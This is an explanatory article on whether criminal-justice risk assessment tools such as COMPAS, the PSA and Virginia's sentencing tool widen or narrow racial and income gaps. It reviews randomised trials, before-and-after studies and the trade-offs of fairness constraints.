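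The researchers then added a rule that release rates had to be the same for every racial group. The Black share of the jail population fell to about 49%, and missed court dates still fell by about 23%, nearly as much as without the rule. The algorithm was therefore accurate enough that a city could greatly reduce the racial gap and still prevent nearly as many missed court dates. But the city would have to choose to adopt the rule, which requires the court to take account of race when it sets the cut-offs. If a city instead used the algorithm to jail fewer people, the number of Black people in jail would also fall, even if their share of the jail population did not.

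### Racial gaps in the algorithm's recommendations

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) applied their test for judges to an algorithm modelled on the one in the New York simulation. They used 595,186 cases from the same city and years, and set the cut-off so that the algorithm recommended release in 73% of cases, the same rate as the judges. Misconduct again meant either a missed court date or a new arrest.

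The algorithm recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was 7.9 points. A simpler formula inspired by the Public Safety Assessment had a gap of 6.7 points, so the algorithm's complexity was not the main cause. Both methods produced a gap even though neither used race as an input.

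The researchers' estimates can be broken down further. The percentages in the table follow from their published figures and are approximate.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommends release, all defendants | 78% | 68% |
| Algorithm recommends release, people who would not miss court or have a new arrest | 85% | 83% |
| Algorithm recommends release, people who would | 65% | 49% |
| Misconduct rate if released, people recommended for release | 29% | 31% |
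| Misconduct rate if released, people recommended for jail | 55% | 70% |

Most of the gap is in the third row, among defendants who would go on to miss court or have a new arrest. The algorithm recommended release for white defendants in this group much more often than for Black defendants. It treated Black and white defendants who would have caused no trouble almost equally, and the small difference at this cut-off was not statistically significant. The phrase "discriminates against Black defendants" in the paper's summary might suggest a stronger finding. The result also differs from the dispute over COMPAS, where false positives among Black defendants caused most of the anger. The treatment is still unequal, because a Black and a white defendant who would both skip court had different chances of waiting for trial at home.

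The last two rows show the opposite. Black defendants recommended for release were slightly riskier than white defendants recommended for release. Among those recommended for jail, Black defendants were probably a good deal riskier, though that estimate is noisy. By the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, the algorithm was, if anything, lenient towards Black defendants. The COMPAS dispute was about the same conflict between standards. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, like ProPublica, compare people by how they would behave if released.

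#### Why the judges' smaller gap is not a clear win

On this measure the judges' gap of roughly 5 percentage points is smaller than the algorithm's 7.9, but that does not necessarily mean judges are fairer. A judge who tossed a coin would have no gap, because the coin would free equal shares of every group, and neither would a judge who could foresee every outcome. Gaps appear when a decision-maker uses real but incomplete information about risk, so some of the judges' advantage may come from making less use of that information.

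The algorithm would probably do better than judges on the earlier test of marginal defendants. A formula with one cut-off applies the same risk threshold to every group, and if its scores are calibrated by race, borderline defendants in each group will misbehave equally often. The judges in Miami and Philadelphia did not meet that standard. Whether the algorithm is less biased than a judge therefore depends on whether bias means requiring Black defendants to be lower-risk, or giving unequal chances to people who would behave the same way.

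The New York algorithm can also be improved. In a follow-up paper, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) adjusted the algorithm's inputs, which eliminated the gap they had measured and made the predictions more accurate.

### Recorded outcomes and obedient judges

All of these comparisons assume that the justice system's records accurately show what people did. If a larger share of the white defendants reoffend without being arrested, comparing people by their actual conduct would probably widen the gap for both the judges and the algorithm, but we can't tell from these data which gap would widen more. Missed court dates depend less on the police, but poverty can cause them.

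Treating every departure from the algorithm's ranking as an error also assumes that judges were trying to predict the same thing. A judge might release a single mother who is likely to miss a hearing, because jailing her would put her children in care. That judge is putting the children's welfare ahead of the risk of a missed hearing, and data on missed hearings cannot show that this priority is wrong. Differing priorities probably do not explain every departure, though. In a study of New York judges described in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from a defendant's characteristics. The true share could be higher, but many judges may not make such mistakes, in which case replacing all of them with a formula would be a poor remedy.

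The New York projections also assume that the algorithm's ranking decides every case. In practice, judges can ignore the score, and if they override it more often for one group than for another, they could undo the projected gains or create a new racial gap.

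## What happened to racial and income gaps when judges were given scores?

Courts that gave judges risk scores usually saw little measurable change in racial gaps. The most rigorous study, a randomised trial in Wisconsin, found no effect. Most weaker studies found that the gaps stayed the same or narrowed. A few found wider gaps, because judges followed lenient recommendations more often for white defendants, or more often in some areas than in others. There is much less evidence on income. In an experiment with invented cases, a score made judges harsher towards a poor defendant, but in real cases in Virginia, judges were more lenient towards unemployed people than towards employed people with the same score.

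### Two randomised trials of the PSA

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether a person can leave jail before trial by signing a promise to return, known as a signature bond, or must deposit cash first. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment there, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, in which chance determined whether the commissioner saw a defendant's PSA scores and the accompanying recommendation. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the commissioner only when the case number was even. The two groups were otherwise alike, so any difference between them that is too large for chance must come from the score.

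The percentages below follow from their counts for the first year of the trial, which cover 1,891 people.

| | Cash bail, commissioner without the score | Cash bail, commissioner with the score |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 24.1% | 26.6% |
| Non-white men | 28.7% | 29.9% |
| White women | 20.9% | 20.6% |
| Non-white women | 21.0% | 8.2% |

The gap between non-white and white men was 4.5 percentage points without the score and 3.3 points with it. Each of the four groups of men had fewer than 400 people, so chance alone could move the gap by about nine points in either direction. The first year's data can therefore rule out a very large effect on the racial gap, but not a moderate one. The drop for non-white women is large but based on few people, 17 out of 81 in one group and 6 out of 73 in the other.

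Raw bail rates also don't account for what each defendant would have done, so Imai and colleagues sorted defendants into types. "Safe" defendants would not reoffend whatever the commissioner decided, "preventable" ones would reoffend only after a lenient decision, and "risky" ones would reoffend in any case. They call a decision fair if it treats people of the same type the same way regardless of race. Nobody can observe a person's type directly, because each defendant gets only one decision, so the researchers estimated it from facts such as age, charges and criminal record. Among men of every type, the score had no detectable effect on the racial gap. The gap between men and women seemed to grow, because decisions became more lenient for women and stricter for some men.

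The commissioner did pay some attention to the score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed a slightly updated version of the same data. Its counts show that when the PSA recommended cash bail, the commissioner imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the commissioner imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 11% after seeing it. The two changes cancelled out, so the overall rate of cash bail stayed at about a quarter. The score did not make decisions significantly more accurate, overall or for white or non-white defendants separately.

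#### The final results

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the whole trial after a two-year follow-up. Seeing the scores again moved commissioners' decisions towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new arrests, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score and 58% when the commissioner did not. But rearrests, missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly. In cases with a score, 28% of people were accused of new criminal activity before their case ended, compared with 27% in cases without one.

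Griffin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. First, the scores did not sort people well, since defendants with high and low scores for missing court missed it at fairly similar rates. Second, bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, so better bail decisions could not have prevented much. Either reason could apply to race as well, because a score that barely changes who stays in jail can do little to widen or narrow the racial gap there. A more accurate tool, or one that judges follow more closely, might have a larger effect in either direction.

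The trial is the best evidence available on whether scores change racial gaps, but it comes from one county. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the 2020 analysis covered only one decision-maker. Someone who sees scores in every second case may also start to reason the same way in the others, which would hide part of the effect. The summary of the final results includes no racial figures or margins of error, so readers cannot tell how large a change the full trial might have missed.

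The PSA had a larger effect on judges' decisions in a second trial, in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first bail decision from files alone, with no hearing and no lawyers. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,855 cases. Judges released 18% of people without requiring cash bail when they had no score and 24% when they had one. Among people for whom the PSA recommended release, the figures were about 20% and 28%. These figures combine people of all races, so they don't show whether the extra releases widened or narrowed the racial gap.

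### Experiments with invented cases

Real defendants who differ in income also differ in other ways, so Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan ran an experiment with an invented case. Practising judges read about a defendant who was either relatively poor or relatively well off, with or without a risk assessment, and all other details stayed the same. The assessment made the judges more likely to send the poorer defendant to prison and less likely to send the richer one.

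Discussing the experiment in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) suggest that the risk information may have triggered negative stereotypes about poor people. If so, removing income from a formula would not solve the problem, because the bias would come from how judges interpret the result. The experiment shows that a score's effect can depend on a defendant's wealth, but it does not show how often this happens in real courts. Participants read a short description, whereas in court lawyers argue over the facts and a person's freedom depends on the decision.

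Ben Green and Yiling Chen found a similar pattern for race in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), an experiment with people recruited online. Participants estimated defendants' risk, and some saw a formula's prediction. The predictions raised participants' estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants. Even participants who saw the formula's prediction were less accurate than the formula. They were not judges and had no training in using the tool, so the result is more a warning about how people use scores than a measurement of what happens in court.

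### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia has the most detailed evidence on real sentencing. Since July 2002, courts across the state have scored people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences if they had no violent convictions and the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. The legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of custody. If a person scored below a cut-off, the cover sheet recommended "alternative punishment", usually probation or a shorter jail term. Judges could ignore the recommendation, and they followed it in only 44% of cases. Most cases end in plea deals, so prosecutors also had a large influence on outcomes.

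Black defendants were less likely to get the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac found that white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to score as low risk than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. The four inputs that contributed most to the racial gap in scores, and therefore in recommendations, were previous time in custody, employment, gender and marital status, the last three of which don't measure criminal conduct.

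#### Did racial gaps in sentences grow?

Higher scores for Black defendants would widen the gap only if judges had previously treated the two groups more equally than the scores did. To find out, Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences in the two years before the tool arrived with those in the two years after. A simple comparison would also pick up anything else that changed in those years, so they used defendants who were not eligible for a score as a control group:

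effect on the racial gap = (change in the gap among eligible defendants) − (change in the gap among ineligible defendants)

A new policy that affected everyone in 2002, for example, would have changed both gaps and cancelled out in the result. The method is still valid only if the two gaps would have changed in the same way without the tool.

The study found no evidence that the racial gap in sentence length changed statewide. But the estimate was imprecise, and the study could have missed an increase of up to about 12% in the length of Black defendants' sentences relative to those of white defendants.

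The result was different in courts where judges seemed to respond most to the score. Black defendants' chance of going to jail or prison there rose by about four percentage points relative to white defendants', and their sentences became about 17% longer. The increase in sentence length meets the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the increase in incarceration falls just short. Part of the increase came from Black defendants' higher scores, and part came from judges being more lenient toward high-scoring white defendants than high-scoring Black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac call this analysis exploratory. The judges who responded most may also differ from other judges in ways unrelated to the tool.

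#### What if judges had always followed the recommendation?

Stevenson and Doleac then simulated sentences under full compliance, where everyone below the cut-off avoided custody and everyone above it got a sentence based only on the risk score and the guidelines. Black defendants' chance of custody rose by 3.7 percentage points relative to white defendants'. When the researchers instead gave short jail terms to low-risk people who would otherwise have gone to prison, the increase was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The simulation is therefore only weak evidence that judges' discretion protected Black defendants from the scores.

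The evidence is much stronger for young defendants. Being under 30 added 13 points to a person's score, while five or more earlier periods in custody added only nine. If judges had always followed the scores, defendants under 23 would have become 15 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older defendants. The actual increase was four percentage points, because judges often spared young people despite their scores.

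Judges' leniency toward young defendants helps explain why the tool disappointed its supporters. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in the published version of the study, report no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Young people reoffend more than older people, so a judge who refuses to jail them gives up much of the benefit that a risk score could offer. Judges may do this deliberately because they see youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac also find that strictly following the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

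#### Unemployed defendants

Virginia's tool gave defendants extra points for being unemployed, but Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were more likely to keep unemployed defendants out of custody than employed ones with the same score and guideline sentence. They suggest that judges may feel sympathy for people who commit crimes out of poverty. Judges seem to have offset at least part of the effect of the extra points, which is the opposite of what happened in the experiment with invented cases.

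The two findings are compatible. The experiment measured how a score changed the treatment of poor people, while the Virginia comparison included only people who already had scores. Judges may have been even more lenient to unemployed defendants before they had the tool, in which case the tool would still have led to harsher treatment.

In 2013 Virginia removed the socio-economic questions from the tool. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that this changed incarceration, sentence lengths, racial gaps or reoffending. The removal is a poor test of whether the questions mattered, because judges were already paying less attention to the tool by then. They had followed 45% to 50% of recommendations for leniency in the early years, and later followed only 35% to 40%.

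#### A more favourable study of the same tool

Another study of Virginia, led by Yi-Jen "Ian" Ho, covered over 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. Its findings were more positive about incarceration but more negative about race. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, a recommendation for alternative punishment raised low-risk offenders' chance of avoiding custody by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Jail terms fell by almost a month on average.

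Ho found that judges treated Black and white defendants about equally based on the risk scores alone. But when the tool recommended leniency, judges rejected the recommendation more often for Black defendants. As a result, Black offenders were 6% less likely to get probation than similar white offenders, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. Judges had usually treated women more leniently than men, and the recommendations reduced that gap.

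Stevenson and Doleac found the racial difference among defendants above the cut-off, where judges were about three percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants than white defendants with the same scores. Below the cut-off, where Ho found the problem, the difference in their data was not statistically significant. The university's announcement does not explain how Ho made Black and white offenders comparable, so it is hard to say which result is more reliable. But both studies suggest that judges' own choices added to the racial gap after they received the scores.

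#### Why the studies disagree on incarceration and reoffending

The studies disagree about incarceration less than they seem to. Ho measured what happened to people who got a recommendation for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac also found a benefit for such people when they compared defendants just below the cut-off with otherwise almost identical defendants just above it. Those just below were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

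When Stevenson and Doleac looked at everyone eligible for a score, they found that harsher treatment of people not rated low risk cancelled out the benefit to those who were. Suppose that 100 people are eligible and 40 of them are low risk. Before the tool, judges jail 28 of the low-risk people and 48 of the other 60, or 76 in total. Afterwards they jail 24 of the low-risk people and 52 of the others, which is still 76. Someone who studied only the low-risk group would conclude that the tool reduced jailing, although the total did not change. Something like this appears to have happened in Virginia, where judges treated the absence of a recommendation as a reason to be tougher.

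The disagreement over reoffending is more serious. Ho reported that about 14% of people reoffended when the judge followed a recommendation for leniency, compared with about 26% when the judge rejected it and chose custody. Ho concluded that following the recommendations reduces reoffending. However, judges may reject the recommendation for people who seem more dangerous than their scores indicate, and those people could have reoffended more often anyway.

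The comparison around the cut-off gave the opposite result, and it is less open to this problem because a difference of a point or two in the score is close to accidental. Defendants just above the cut-off spent more time in custody and were eight percentage points less likely than those just below it to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing, partly because people in custody have less opportunity to commit crimes. Across all eligible defendants, Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable fall in reoffending, and their main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point. Their result is better evidence of the tool's effect on crime, though Ho may still be right that many low-risk people can stay out of custody without much danger to the public.

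### Bail in Kentucky

Early research on bail in Kentucky found that racial gaps grew after courts adopted risk assessment. Stevenson and Doleac cite separate studies by Stevenson and by Alex Albright, and attribute the increase largely to regional differences in how much judges used the tool.

This can happen even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. In an invented example, two counties each have 100 low-risk defendants, and judges in both used to release half of them without bail. A new tool recommends releasing all of them. Judges in the first county often follow the recommendation, while judges in the second ignore it.

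| | Low-risk defendants | Released before | Released after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First county | 80 white, 20 Black | 50% | 80% |
| Second county | 20 white, 80 Black | 50% | 50% |
| All white defendants | 100 | 50% | 74% |
| All Black defendants | 100 | 50% | 56% |

The racial gap grows from zero to 18 percentage points because most of the white defendants live where judges follow the tool. In this case, persuading the second county's judges to use the tool would narrow the gap, but changing the formula would not.

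In later work, Albright tested how judges respond to a recommendation itself, apart from the information in a score. She used a natural experiment in which bail judges got recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. She suggests that it makes mistakes less damaging for judges, who can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime. Several Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac much the same. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% after its introduction, possibly because judges could use a low score to defend shorter sentences against political criticism.

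Albright (2023) found that recommendations for leniency widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. The gap widened because some judges followed the recommendations more closely than others, which also explained the regional pattern in the earlier research.

### The federal trend

Racial gaps in the federal courts narrowed while pretrial officers were adopting the PTRA, the federal risk tool introduced in 2009. Judges agree with the officers' recommendations on detention about 87% of the time. Lowenkamp, Skeem and Montoya (2024), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations*, examined 653,643 cases from October 2004 to March 2024. For each month they calculated

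ratio = share of Black defendants recommended for detention ÷ share of white defendants recommended for detention

A ratio of 1 means officers recommended detention equally often for both groups. The researchers fitted a straight line to the monthly ratios. The line starts at 1.68 and falls by 0.0022 a month, reaching 1.17 after 234 months. By this estimate, officers were 68% more likely to recommend detention for Black defendants than for white defendants at the start, and 17% more likely at the end.

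The researchers describe this as a 75% fall in racial disparity, because the excess over equal treatment fell from 68% to 17%. The ratio itself fell by about 30%. The straight line also exaggerates the starting point. A more flexible model in the same paper estimates a ratio of 1.56 in 2004, rising slightly until 2011 and then falling to about 1.18. By that estimate, the excess fell by about 69%, which is still a large decline.

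#### Did the tool cause it?

Lowenkamp and colleagues looked for a change in October 2011, when officers first completed more than half of their assessments before the defendant's hearing. The ratio dropped by about 0.08 then and continued to fall by about 0.005 a month until mid-2014. It showed no further significant change in July 2014, when completing the tool became part of officers' official workload. The pattern fits the idea that a structured assessment made officers rely less on criminal history or on unconscious bias.

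This is still weak evidence that the tool narrowed the federal racial gap, as the researchers stress. The whole federal system adopted the tool, so there are no similar courts without it for comparison. Racial gaps were also shrinking elsewhere. The researchers cite state prisons, where the disparity between Black and white imprisonment rates fell by 40% between 2000 and 2020. Changes in policing, prosecution or attitudes could have narrowed the federal gap even without the tool.

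The choice of date is another difficulty. Use of the PTRA grew over several years, and the 50% mark, reached in October 2011, is a convenient threshold. Any other change around that time would look like an effect of the tool. Virginia's study also used a before-and-after comparison, but it is considerably stronger because it had ineligible defendants as a control group.

The ratio can also fall while the situation gets worse. Suppose officers recommend detention for 40% of white and 60% of Black defendants, and later for 60% and 80%. The ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.33, but the gap is still 20 percentage points and more people of both races are in jail. The federal detention rate did rise over the period, to more than two-thirds of defendants. The drop in 2011 remained after Lowenkamp and colleagues adjusted for the detention rate and several types of charge, so rising detention probably does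 not explain all of it. Lowenkamp also helped develop the PTRA, which is another reason to want an independent study with a control group.

### What a review of 21 studies found

*Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments* (Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent, 2024) reviewed 21 US studies, published from 2000 onwards, of how risk tools affected racial or ethnic gaps in legal decisions. Sixteen of the studies concerned decisions before trial.

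| Finding | Studies | Rated strong | Rated moderate or weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new or wider gaps | 10 | 5 of these 18 | 13 of these 18 |
| Narrower gaps | 8 | (included above) | (included above) |
| Harsher outcomes for one racial group | 3 | 1 | 2 |

One of the more encouraging studies examined a pretrial tool from Ohio. Before courts used it, non-white and Hispanic defendants were 40% more likely than white defendants to stay in jail before trial, and the gap narrowed afterwards. Three studies found harm. In one, white probationers with low scores got longer sentences than Black probationers with similar scores. The other two found harsher outcomes for Black defendants, and both had a weak rating.

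Lawson and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence that risk tools widen racial gaps. That seems right, but the count of 18 studies to three makes the tools look safer than the evidence allows. A study that detects no change may be too small to detect one, as with the first year's data from Dane County. At least two of the eight favourable studies were simulations of what would have happened if officials had followed a tool. Three of the 21 examined a wider reform of juvenile detention, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from the tool. In seven of the ten studies with no effect, the decisions were already unequal and stayed that way.

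The quality of the studies is a larger concern. Lawson and colleagues rated six studies strong, seven moderate and eight weak. Many studies did not account for differences between the groups, such as arrest history, or left out people who should have been assessed but were not. The reviewers consider comparing outcomes before and after adoption the best design, but only two of the five strong studies that found no harm used it. The ratings also involve judgement, since pairs of reviewers initially agreed on only 68% of them.

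Their treatment of Virginia shows how such judgements can affect the overall count. They rated Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 paper weak, mentioning unanswered questions about its statistical model, although it had both a before-and-after comparison and a control group. They also counted it as evidence of harm to Black defendants, but its main result was that racial gaps did not detectably change across the state. The finding of harm came from an exploratory analysis of the courts that responded most to the scores. Moving the paper to the "no change" group would make the count even more favourable to risk tools, but ignoring it would discard one of the few studies of what happens where judges take the scores seriously.

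The review covers only race and ethnicity and excludes experiments with invented cases, so it does not test the finding that a score made judges harsher towards a poor defendant.

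## Can the bias be taken out of the tool, and at what cost?

Developers can remove some of the bias by narrowing the racial gap in labels or error rates, and a small reduction may have almost no downside. Closing the gap completely usually means detaining some people with a lower recorded risk in place of others with a higher one. One study of Broward County estimated that this would raise violent crime by released defendants by 4% to 9%, depending on the definition of fairness. Critics reply that biased arrest records inflate such estimates. Technical remedies cannot settle that dispute because they don't show who offends without being arrested.

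### Changing what the formula counts

The simplest remedy is to delete an input. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that leaving out neighbourhood can improve predictions of offending if its link with arrests is much stronger than its link with crime. But nobody can observe the link with crime directly, so the decision often depends on an assumption that developers cannot check.

Deleting minor arrests would do more for people from heavily policed areas. The invented tool estimated that an unemployed 24-year-old man with four arrests had a 52% chance of reoffending, and labeled him high risk. If two of those arrests were for possessing cannabis and the tool didn't count them, the estimate would fall to 38% and his label to medium. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think drug arrests are so skewed that tools should not use them to predict recidivism.

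A developer who deleted minor arrests would also have to refit the formula, which might then give more weight to factors that tend to accompany them, such as unemployment. The benefit would be limited too, because among men in federal prisons, criminal history of every kind accounts for about half of the gap between Black and white PATTERN scores, and minor arrests can account for only part of that half.

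The law professor Sandra Mayson points out in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that if the event a tool predicts is more common in one group's records, an accurate tool will predict it more often for that group, whichever inputs it uses. Removing inputs until the gap between groups disappears would also remove much of the tool's ability to predict. She therefore considers it more important to choose the right outcome to predict than to choose the right inputs.

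#### Predicting only violent crime

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues fitted a formula to predict only violent rearrests. They used every available fact except race from ProPublica's data on 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County. The formula's AUC was 0.75, slightly better than the 0.73 of COMPAS's violence score.

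If a court used this formula to detain the riskiest 30% of defendants, it would detain 40% of the Black defendants and 18% of the white defendants. Among people with no violent arrest in the following two years, it would detain 32% of the Black defendants and 14% of the white defendants. In relative terms, that gap is at least as large as the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates for any new arrest, which were 45% and 23%.

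Over-policing is a less convincing explanation for this gap, because arrests for violence match victims' accounts fairly well in national data. It could still contribute, since the formula counts earlier convictions of every kind. Violent arrests are also rare, so developers have fewer cases to learn from. Predicting only violence therefore gives a court a more relevant score, but it may not narrow the gap.

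#### Telling the formula a person's race

The argument for making a formula fairer by adding race is that the same record can mean different things, depending on how heavily police watch a group.

But race, like neighbourhood, can raise a heavily policed group's scores when they ought to fall if the formula is fitted to rearrests. Including race can correct for unequal records only if developers can fit the formula to an outcome less skewed than arrest.

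Checks of deployed tools suggest that the effect of adding race would vary. In PATTERN, it would lower Black men's scores for general reoffending relative to white men's, but raise their scores for violence. In Cook County, adding race would raise Black defendants' predicted risk of a new arrest. In Broward County, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that adding race did not improve the AUC.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman supports a narrower use of race, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai endorse it. Developers would use race only to decide which other facts the tool counts. For example, if frequent moves predicted reoffending among white people but not among Black people, the tool could ignore moves when scoring Black people. This approach would remove some errors, but the tool would still treat arrests as an accurate measure of reoffending. The approach may also face legal objections in the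 United States.

### Different cut-offs for different groups

A court can also leave the scores alone and change what it does with them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked out the cost of this with a simple measure. Let p be the chance that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the cost of detaining someone, measured in violent crimes. Then

net benefit of detaining a person = p − c

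If a court would detain up to five people to prevent one violent crime, the risk threshold c is 0.2. Detaining someone with a 30% risk brings a gain of 0.1, and detaining someone with a 10% risk brings a loss of 0.1. The best policy by this measure is to detain everyone whose risk is above c, whatever their race.

That policy will almost never produce equal detention rates or equal false positive rates, because risk is spread differently within each group. Even two groups with the same average risk can differ in this way, since one may have more people at the extremes. The researchers proved that giving each group its own cut-off meets either requirement with the least loss.

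Suppose equal detention rates require a cut-off of 10% for white defendants and 20% for Black defendants. The court will then detain a white defendant with a 12% risk of violent crime and release a Black defendant with an 18% risk. For every hundred such pairs, detaining the lower-risk defendant instead of the higher-risk one adds an expected six violent crimes.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the total for Broward County by comparing three requirements with a single cut-off, keeping the share of defendants detained at 30%. "Lower-risk" in the table means a single cut-off would have released the person.

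| Requirement | Share of detainees who are lower-risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

People usually mean these figures when they speak of the "cost of fairness." The figures use the safest possible use of the formula as the baseline, rather than what courts do now, and this makes a large difference. In the New York simulation, the algorithm lost little of its advantage over the judges when it had to release every racial group at the same rate. A city could impose that requirement and still do better than its judges, at least on missed court dates.

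The measure also covers only immediate effects, so it leaves out the jobs people lose in detention and any crime that results later. It counts violent rearrests, not violent crimes.

Some reformers accept the drawbacks of removing the bias. *Reprogramming Fairness*, an article on sentencing algorithms, proposes a standard based on equal error rates and modelled on affirmative action in higher education. Mayson objects that separate cut-offs sort people by their rank within a racial group instead of by their own risk. Mayson also argues that if Black defendants in the data really are more likely to commit some crime, a tool that treats the groups as identical will miss more of those crimes. Most crime is between people of the same race, so the victims will mostly be Black. But Black communities would also benefit, because fewer of their harmless members would go to jail.

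### Is the cost overstated?

Developers can also build fairness into the formula itself. A computer normally picks the weights that make the fewest errors, but developers can limit its choice to weights that keep the gap between groups below a set level. This does not avoid the trade-off, because the proof about cut-offs covers every possible decision rule. A formula constrained this way can at best do as well as separate cut-offs for each group.

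Cofone and Khern-am-nuai applied such constraints to the COMPAS data and reached a different conclusion about the trade-off. They argue that race causes higher COMPAS scores and that models enlarge the racial gap in their data. Their strongest argument is that the accuracy lost to fairness is mostly accuracy at predicting biased arrests.

#### Does race cause higher scores?

Black people's risk scores were 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people in comparisons using three methods. The first method weights people so that the two groups are similar on the recorded facts. The second matches each Black person with a similar person of another race and leaves out anyone without a match. The third, a causal forest, uses many decision trees to sort people into small groups with similar traits, then compares scores within each group.

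All three methods assume that the comparison includes every relevant difference between the groups. This is very doubtful here. COMPAS does not use race, so two people with identical inputs get identical scores, and any remaining gap must come from inputs the comparison left out.

The article says it accounts for criminal history and socio-economic status, but its list of variables includes no prior arrests, convictions, job or income. It does include sex, year of birth, marital status, custody status and the recommended level of supervision. Part of the estimated effect of race therefore probably comes from longer criminal records. Some of those records may result from over-policing, but the method cannot separate them from the rest. Chouldechova's earlier analysis is better evidence, because she adjusted for prior offences and still found a gap.

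Even the size of the effect is uncertain, because the margins of error fit a gap of 0.12 to 0.19 points on the ten-point scale better than a gap of 12% to 19%.

#### Do models enlarge the gap?

In the COMPAS data, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score. When Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained an ordinary logistic regression on the data, the ratio in its predictions rose to 2.66. They conclude that common models both copy bias and amplify it.

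The regression was trained to predict COMPAS's own scores, not rearrests, so it does not directly test whether COMPAS exaggerated the racial difference in arrests. ProPublica's figures, after Barenstein's correction, show that COMPAS's labels did exaggerate it. Black defendants were 1.4 times as likely as white defendants to have a new arrest, but 1.8 times as likely to be labeled medium or high risk.

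That does not mean the formula was faulty, because labels exaggerate differences by turning a range of probabilities into a yes or no. The flawless hypothetical tool in the COMPAS section gave twice as many high-risk labels to a group that reoffended only 1.3 times as often. A court that looked at percentages instead of labels would avoid some of this exaggeration.

#### What the constrained models did

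Cofone and Khern-am-nuai produced a series of models with smaller and smaller racial gaps, then checked their predictions against rearrests. One experiment aimed to label the same share of each group high risk, and another aimed for equal error rates. The table is based on their counts for 621 Black people and 623 others. Of these 1,244 people, 441 reoffended and 803 did not.

| Model | High-risk labels, Black / others | Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | Reoffenders labelled low risk | Correct |
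|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, first experiment | 218 / 82 | 90 | 231 | 74% |
| Constrained to equal shares | 14 / 9 | 3 | 421 | 66% |
| Ordinary, second experiment | 296 / 135 | 141 | 151 | 77% |
| Constrained towards equal error rates | 156 / 63 | 39 | 261 | 76% |

The first constrained model reached near-equality by labelling almost everyone low risk. It was right in 66% of cases, compared with 65% for assuming that nobody would reoffend, so it predicted little better than that assumption.

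The second constrained model is better evidence for their case. It labelled about half as many people high risk as the ordinary model did, and was right almost as often. It gave that label to far fewer people who did not reoffend, although it missed 110 more reoffenders. But it did not equalise the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, it still labelled 7.5% of Black people and 2.7% of others high risk.

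#### Accuracy at predicting what?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai mainly argue that these error counts use the wrong measure, arrests instead of crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a model that lowers Black people's scores will look less accurate when tested against arrests but may predict crime better. On this view, making the tool fairer does not reduce public safety as long as the adjustment is no larger than the bias in the arrests.

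The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on how large the bias is. Labelling the same share of each group high risk would be the right target if the groups really reoffended at the same rate. In the test data, 42% of Black people and 29% of others were arrested again. For the true rates to be equal, reoffenders who are not Black would have to be about a third less likely to be caught than Black reoffenders. That is plausible for drug offences, where the difference in Mitchell and Caudy's survey was about 40%. For violence, the two comparisons with victims' accounts imply a difference somewhere between zero and about 17%.

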